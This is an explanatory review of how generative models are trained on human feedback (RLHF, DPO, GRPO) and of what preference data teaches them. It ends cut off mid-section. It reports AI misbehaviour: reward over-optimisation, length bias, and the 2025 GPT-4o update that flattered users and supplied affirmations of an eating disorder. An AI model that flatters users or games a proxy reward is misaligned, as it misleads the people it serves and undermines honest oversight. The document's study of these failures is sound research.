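# Learning from corrective feedback in text, image and music generators

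## How a generative model is corrected

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large number of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are generative models, and so are systems that turn a written description into a picture or a song. Training teaches a model to imitate its examples, which include clumsy prose and dull music as well as good work, so people correct its output. Corrective feedback is any judgement of a model's output that somebody uses to improve that output or later ones.

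Developers can use a correction to change the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds to every future request. Or a user can leave the weights alone and ask for another version of a single output. The best-known way of changing the weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) attributes much of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

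It is less clear how correction changes a model. The model may gain a skill it lacked, use an existing skill more reliably, or pick up the habits of whoever judged its outputs. A higher score after training could result from any of these.

### Probabilities over outputs

Given a prompt, a generator assigns a probability to each output it could produce, then draws one. A language model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything before it, and the program draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Music generators can work the same way. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) sets out to improve MusicLM, a Google system that relies on a neural codec to turn recordings into sequences of discrete codes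 and a model to predict each next code. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. In flow-matching models, a network computes at each step the direction in which the partly formed image should move. Once the starting noise is fixed, this procedure is deterministic, which is a problem for training methods that need a probability for every step. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a little fresh noise at each step so that the step has a range of possible results and training can make some of them more likely.

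Correction by training therefore means the same thing in all three media. It moves probability from some outputs to others.

### Forms of feedback

Suppose a user asks a language model for a story of under 300 words about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter. The draft reads well, except that the keeper burns the letter unopened in the second paragraph and reads it aloud in the last. The form of the feedback determines how much information about this mistake reaches the model.

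The least informative form of correction is a choice, in which the reader sees the draft next to another story and picks the other one. This provides one bit of information and doesn't show that the letter was the problem, since the reader may just have liked the other opening. Cideron and colleagues collected such choices from users of MusicLM, who heard two 20-second clips for each prompt and could give one of them a trophy. The researchers deliberately gave no instructions because they wanted to measure overall taste rather than a particular musical attribute. Choices are easy to collect, and Wang and colleagues argue that when two images are close in quality, deciding which is better is usually more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score.

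A score puts the draft on a scale, say two stars out of five. A five-point score carries at most 2.3 bits, which is still little information, but it lets developers compare outputs that nobody saw side by side. It also depends on each rater's own idea of what two stars means. For one part of their work, Cideron and colleagues had three people rate each clip from 1 to 5 and told them to judge only acoustic quality, so that their opinion of the music would not affect the score.

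An automatic check replaces the person with a program. A word counter passes the lighthouse story at 280 words, regardless of the burnt letter. Checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time, so they are attractive when a program can test what matters. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one and return 1 or 0. Other checks give graded scores. Cideron and colleagues, for example, used a separate model to score how closely a clip matches its caption, from −1 to 1.

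A critique is feedback in words: "She burns the letter in paragraph two, so she can't read it at the end." Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place critiques between two extremes. A reward or a preference label carries about one bit per output, while a full demonstration contains the whole solution but is expensive to write. A critique costs less than a demonstration and can still locate the error, name the constraint that the draft broke, or suggest a repair. (It can also be useless. "I didn't like the ending" is a critique too.)

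In an edit, the reader fixes the story directly. Changing "burned the letter" to "pocketed the letter" shows exactly where the problem was and what would have fixed it, but not why it was a problem. A model given only the changed word might just as easily learn to avoid writing about fire. An edit also provides a choice between two versions without extra work from the reader, who presumably prefers the edited story to the original.

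### One story, two routes

In iterative review, the user types a critique, and the program joins the original request, the draft and the critique into one longer prompt. The model then draws a new story from the probabilities it assigns given that prompt. In the notation of Song and colleagues, the prompt for round $h$ is $x_h = f(x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, c_{h-1})$, where $y$ is the output, $c$ is the critique, and $f$ may simply paste them together. In the new story, the keeper may pocket the letter instead of burning it. But the model's weights have not changed, so the next person who asks for a lighthouse story in a fresh session is as likely as before to get a burnt letter. First-turn performance, the quality of a model's first answer before any feedback in the session, stays the same unless the model is trained on the critiques themselves.

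In reward-based fine-tuning, developers combine the reader's choice against the lighthouse story with thousands of choices about other stories. They fit a reward model to the whole collection, which is a second model that predicts a person's judgement as a number. The generator then writes new stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody corrects the lighthouse story itself, so any effect appears in later stories for other people.

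The basic form of this pipeline can't use the words of a critique, because the algorithm needs a number. Whether the generator gets better at continuity depends on whether continuity separated the chosen stories from the rejected ones. If the chosen stories also tended to be longer, the reward model may score length, and the generator will then write long stories. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF.

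### From choices to scores

A choice is not a number, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A story that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. During training, the reward model scores pairs of stories and receives a penalty of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ for each pair. If it scores the chosen story 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the rejected story 1 point higher, the penalty is 1.31. The pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change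 its weights the most.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, as Lambert points out, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) generalize this in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showing that two reward functions predict the same choices if the difference between their scores depends only on the prompt. If readers only compare pieces written for the same request, their choices don't show whether a good lighthouse story should score higher than a good limerick.

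The rule also assumes that each output has one score, and it treats disagreement among judges as noise around that score. If half the readers think the burnt letter is a blunder and the other half think it is a clever hint that the keeper knew its contents all along, Bradley–Terry records something close to a tie. The formula also requires preferences to be consistent across pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, but people's preferences may not follow this pattern. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well in practice, which seems about right for such a simple formula.

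### Reward minus a charge for drift

With scores in hand, the obvious plan would be to train the generator until its average score is as high as possible. Developers rarely do quite that. They usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this training. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ is

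$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the expected reward. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on outputs resembling those it saw in training, so the generator should stay close to them, and without the penalty the generator may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The same trade-off appears in the training of MusicRL and in *FestDPO* (2026), a method for generators that produce their output in a few steps.

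The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the lighthouse story can end in three ways. The keeper reads the letter she burned (starting probability 0.7, reward 0), the letter never comes up again (0.2, reward 1), or she reads a letter she had kept in her pocket (0.1, reward 2). At $\beta = 1$ the three products are 0.7, $0.2e \approx 0.54$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, turns them into probabilities.

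| Ending | Reward | Starting probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the burnt letter | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Letter forgotten | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Reads the pocketed letter | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Expected reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Halving $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, nearly doubles the share of the best ending. The flawed ending still occurs at both settings, and at $\beta = 1$ it is almost as common as the best one because it was seven times as common in the original model. Putting all the probability on the pocketed letter would earn a reward of 2, but the divergence would be $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, for a total of −0.30 at $\beta = 1$. By comparison, leaving the model unchanged scores 0.40, and the optimum scores 0.68.

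If there were a fourth ending, better than the other three, to which the starting model gave probability zero, it would stay at zero whatever its reward, because zero times any exponential is zero. Language models seldom assign exactly zero, but very small probabilities behave in much the same way. An ending with a starting probability of one in a billion and a reward of 10 would reach only about one in 90,000 at $\beta = 1$. An algorithm that draws samples and scores them would most likely never draw that ending, so it could not reinforce it.

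Nobody can compute the optimum directly for real text, because the normalising sum runs over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. The resulting method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generator on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Another option is to use reinforcement learning, which approaches the optimum by trial and error.

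### The GRPO calculation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for the trial-and-error approach. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of an older method, PPO, which needs an additional large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO draws several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. Each output's advantage is

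$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four lighthouse stories and only the first keeps its letter intact, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The first story gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update raises the probability of the first story and lowers that of the other three. A clipping rule stops the update from pushing an output's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling, and a KL penalty applies as before.

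When the reward is based only on the finished output, every token in a story receives the same advantage. Because this reward doesn't identify which sentence made a story fail, training lowers the probability of the good sentences along with the bad one. Good sentences also appear in successful stories, so these misplaced penalties average out, but only over many samples.

If all four stories fail (0, 0, 0, 0) or all four succeed (1, 1, 1, 1), every numerator is zero, and so is the denominator. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of training on automatically checkable answers. The advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group apart from any effect of the KL penalty. The training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps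 only samples with a nonzero advantage and collects them until they fill a batch.

This can happen often. If each output succeeds with probability $p$, the outputs in a group of $N$ all succeed or all fail with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. Song and colleagues derive this expression for groups of revised answers, but it holds for any group with right-or-wrong rewards. With a 10% success rate and groups of four, about two thirds of groups are wasted. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question, which at the same success rate wastes only about one group in a thousand. But when the model gets a question right once in a thousand tries, 94% of groups of 64 still contain no success.

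Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences in reward. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. When a reward model gives four similar images almost identical scores, the division turns what may be pure noise into a full-sized correction, which Wang and colleagues call an "illusory advantage". Some researchers drop the division for reasons like this. Lambert notes that a lone success among many failures is then reinforced less, though such successes may be the most instructive samples in the batch.

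### Over-optimisation

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the rating people would give. Over-optimisation is training on this score past the point where people's ratings would stop improving and start to fall. The proxy score typically keeps rising, so the training curves alone will not show the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised generators against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping early. This suggests that the penalty limits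 how far the generator moves from its starting point without improving the direction it moves in, though they caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

How far a generator can safely be optimized against a reward model depends on how much feedback the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula closely fits their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In both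 studies the "true" judgement comes from a single model with consistent preferences, so the general shape of the results probably applies to human judges better than the particular numbers do.

### pass@k

When outputs are either right or wrong, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples for a prompt is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@20 of 64% and a pass@100 of over 99%.

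Comparing pass@$k$ at small and large $k$ helps to separate how reliably a model succeeds from whether it can succeed at all. If training lifts pass@1 from 5% to 60% on a problem and leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model has become more reliable at something it could already do, which is called sharpening. Unlocking means that the trained model produces correct outputs on prompts where the starting model produced none in a stated number of samples. The number of samples matters because a model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 37% chance of producing no correct output in a hundred samples.

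## Text trained on human comparisons

Researchers tried training summarisers on human choices early on, because the usual automatic scores, which count words shared with a reference summary, track quality poorly. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019. Their raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. The researchers often disagreed with the raters about which summaries were good.

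Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, repeated the attempt at OpenAI and supervised the raters much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. By the end the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The team collected 64,832 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the summariser by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

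About 61% of the time, people preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to those written by the Reddit posters. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

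The researchers also used human judges to measure over-optimisation, whereas the later scaling studies used a model. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that raters liked less.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request a customer might make. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had been trained to continue text from the internet and often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts.

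OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers using an early version of the system. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

Next, the contractors ranked outputs from the models, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so ranking produces comparisons quickly, but the pairs reuse the same nine texts. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same update and averaging the Bradley–Terry penalty over them. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when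 the generator had 175 billion.

In the last step, PPO trained the generator against the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts, with the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty. No one rated outputs during this step. The training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original kind of training text reversed much of this decline, while a larger KL penalty lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores. The whole process took far less computing than building GPT-3. The largest reinforcement learning run used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

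Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They also preferred it 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate demonstrations, so training on comparisons improved the answers beyond what demonstrations alone had achieved. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

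Much of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 looks like more reliable use of skills that GPT-3 already had. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, with no extra training, cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. In one example, InstructGPT explained the purpose of a list in a piece of code, though not quite correctly, and GPT-3 could answer the same question about half the time. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. That is harder to explain as imitation of the raters, but the researchers tested it only on hand-picked prompts and did not count successes.

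InstructGPT learned some of its raters' habits. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it generated a reply that nobody could accurately predict the result, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because their instructions told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting the limits of one's knowledge), and the reward model learned this preference.

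The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on, so they had learned more than the preferences of a few individuals.

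The people who made the comparisons were all doing the same paid job. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, working from instructions that OpenAI wrote. The prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Only one person judged most comparisons, so the data usually doesn't show where a second person would have disagreed.

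### What the comparisons contain

Someone had to notice the hedging answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search the data for such habits before training, without choosing in advance which ones to look for.

A dataset of choices has both measurable and expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the paired responses differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response people chose. If both lighthouse stories in every pair keep the letter intact, the choices can't show whether readers care about continuity. Measurable preferences depend only on how the developers produced the responses, so developers can check them before paying for any judgements.

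The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features, then compresses the difference. It had 32 features, of which only about four were active for a typical pair. Given five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, a language model describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model labels 300 other pairs using that description, and the researchers discard the feature if its activity doesn't correlate significantly with the labels.

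Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(b + w_j z_j + c\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more response A has of feature $j$ than response B does, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The weight $w_j$ shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice after accounting for length.

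Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. LMArena contains votes from a website where users compare chatbots. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, covers helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and a Reddit dataset uses upvotes on comments as a sign of preference. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety, and the data mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the results are mostly about taste and manner.

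On the five datasets that the study focuses on, a few features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement achieved by the full embeddings. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts per dataset accounted for much of what the embeddings could predict. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where people's choices evidently depended on things that the method misses. One of these may be the prompt, since the features describe only the responses. Adding information about how prompt and response interact improved predictions more on HH-RLHF than it did on average.

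The features also resemble reasons that people give. Some raters in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature. The figure was 33% for randomly chosen inactive features, so a fair number of the matches are probably loose.

The table lists some of the differences that predicted choices in each dataset and the change in win rate, in percentage points, at equal length.

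| Dataset | Difference between the responses | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
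| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

People in every dataset liked direct answers and structured formatting, but they disagreed about most other things. A flippant joke in place of advice made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, and less likely on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, while in PRISM a dislike of informality was the largest effect the researchers found. Reddit users preferred a critical stance, which Community Alignment raters disliked. Developers often mix datasets like these, and a single reward model then treats the disagreement between them as noise.

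Raters within a single dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, they preferred bullet points to paragraphs by a wide margin on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A model that learns the average preference will give that 18% bullet points.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start a conversation about values, but they measure different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with "diverse values", so its responses differ more in substance, such as how much they discuss community or the environment. The way responses are generated therefore determines much of what a model can learn from a dataset.

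In many of the LMArena comparisons where users voted against a refusal, one chatbot had correctly turned down a toxic request and the other had complied. Movva and colleagues tested the effect of reversing these choices. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would score 25%. After they flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest anti-refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, still less than half. Scores on mathematics, instruction following and other abilities did not change significantly.

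### A liking for the familiar

If raters tend to choose the more conventional of two good answers, training will favour conventional answers even though nobody asked for them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a narrow set of answers when many others would do as well. In their illustration, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. Image generators also lose variety in training.

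They suppose that the reward has a part for real quality and a part for familiarity, and they measure familiarity by the probability that a base model, one without any training on feedback, assigns to the text:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}.$$

They estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

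Substituting this reward into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the lighthouse story has three equally good openings, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the bias, training does not change these probabilities because the rewards are equal. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent $\gamma$ is 2 and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. With a weaker KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6 and the most familiar opening has a 95% share. More feedback would not fix this, because even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their bias.

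The algebra is sound, but the measurement supports a weaker claim than the one Zhang and colleagues make. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model, so the raters could have been rewarding clarity. The fit also uses log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so putting 0.57 into the exponent would not predict how much variety a real model should lose.

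Results from summarisation are also some evidence against a general preference for probable text. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their feedback-trained models, people chose the summary with the higher log-probability no more than half the time. This isn't a clean test, because longer summaries usually have lower total probability and people preferred longer summaries. But it does mean that a preference for typical text can be too weak to detect alongside other preferences.

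There is better evidence that training on comparisons reduces variety, whatever the reason. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. But the outcome doesn't depend on the method alone. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. Two branches of the family were trained with the same sequence of methods but different data, and they ended up with different amounts of diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can also either increase or decrease a model's diversity, and some models come out more varied than the writing they are meant to match. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes of mode collapse.

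At least some of the lost variety is still in the model, though training seems to have made it rare in response to the usual requests. *Verbalized Sampling* tested a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes. In creative writing, this prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one piece at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without changing any weights. The probabilities may not matter much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once without them worked about as well.

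### From the choices to the trained model

A feature can predict people's choices without appearing in the trained generator's text. The reward model may fail to learn the feature or give it too much weight, and training may raise the generator's score in some other way.

In the summarising experiments, Stiennon and colleagues compared people with the reward model by asking raters to make small edits that improved summaries. Other raters preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. When somebody swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97% of cases. But when the improving edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had learned to give length more weight than the raters did, perhaps because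 longer summaries usually covered more of the post and length is easy to detect.

The dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment could mislead a reward model in a similar way. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the losing responses mentioned sustainability where it was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could fit these choices by learning to penalise either irrelevance or any mention of the environment. The researchers point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices.

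Most of the evidence about the generator itself is circumstantial. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on LMArena votes made models less safe and training on HH-RLHF made them more overconfident, and both results fit the features they found. The evidence from InstructGPT is also circumstantial. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training. When the researchers later asked the model for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The model seems to have learned to follow requests, which is close to what the raters were rewarding, rather than to avoid toxic language in general. Researchers also trace sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to preference data.

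*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* proposes examining the trained generator's internal activity. The researchers train probes, which are small models, to estimate from this activity the feedback that an output would have received, and they compare these estimates with the real feedback to see where they differ. They first convert the activity into sparse features, much as Movva and colleagues do with embeddings, so that a person can see which features a probe relies on. They then check those features against descriptions written by GPT-4.

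A probe can show that a model's activity contains information about what raters liked, but the model may not use that information when it generates text. One test would be to alter the features the probe relies on and see whether the text changes. Another would be to extend the LMArena relabelling by training two generators from the same starting point, one against each reward model, and comparing their output.

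## Text trained on users' reactions

Users of a released chatbot judge answers to their own questions, by their own standards and without pay, whereas paid raters follow instructions and often judge answers to other people's questions. ChatGPT users, for example, can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them even when it shouldn't have.

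### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI first explained itself in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT a year earlier. The reward for each update depended on several things, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

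The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' clicks. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or explain how it turned clicks into scores.

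The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of rating that training had rewarded, and a model that had learned to earn those ratings would probably pass.

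Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

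The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation) as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

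Evidence from outside OpenAI confirms the behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. The only evidence for the role of the thumbs data is OpenAI's own explanation, which the company called an early assessment.

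OpenAI's two accounts also differ a little. In the first, it describes thumbs data as a normal part of training and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it describes the thumbs reward as an addition in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used such a reward. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way. OpenAI did not report the obvious experiment of training the same update without the thumbs signal.

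### How approval becomes agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences should make a model more sycophantic. They start from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$. Consider a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model endorses the belief, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the replies that endorse it and the replies that don't. In this notation, their result gives the probability of endorsement after training as

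$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Endorsement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

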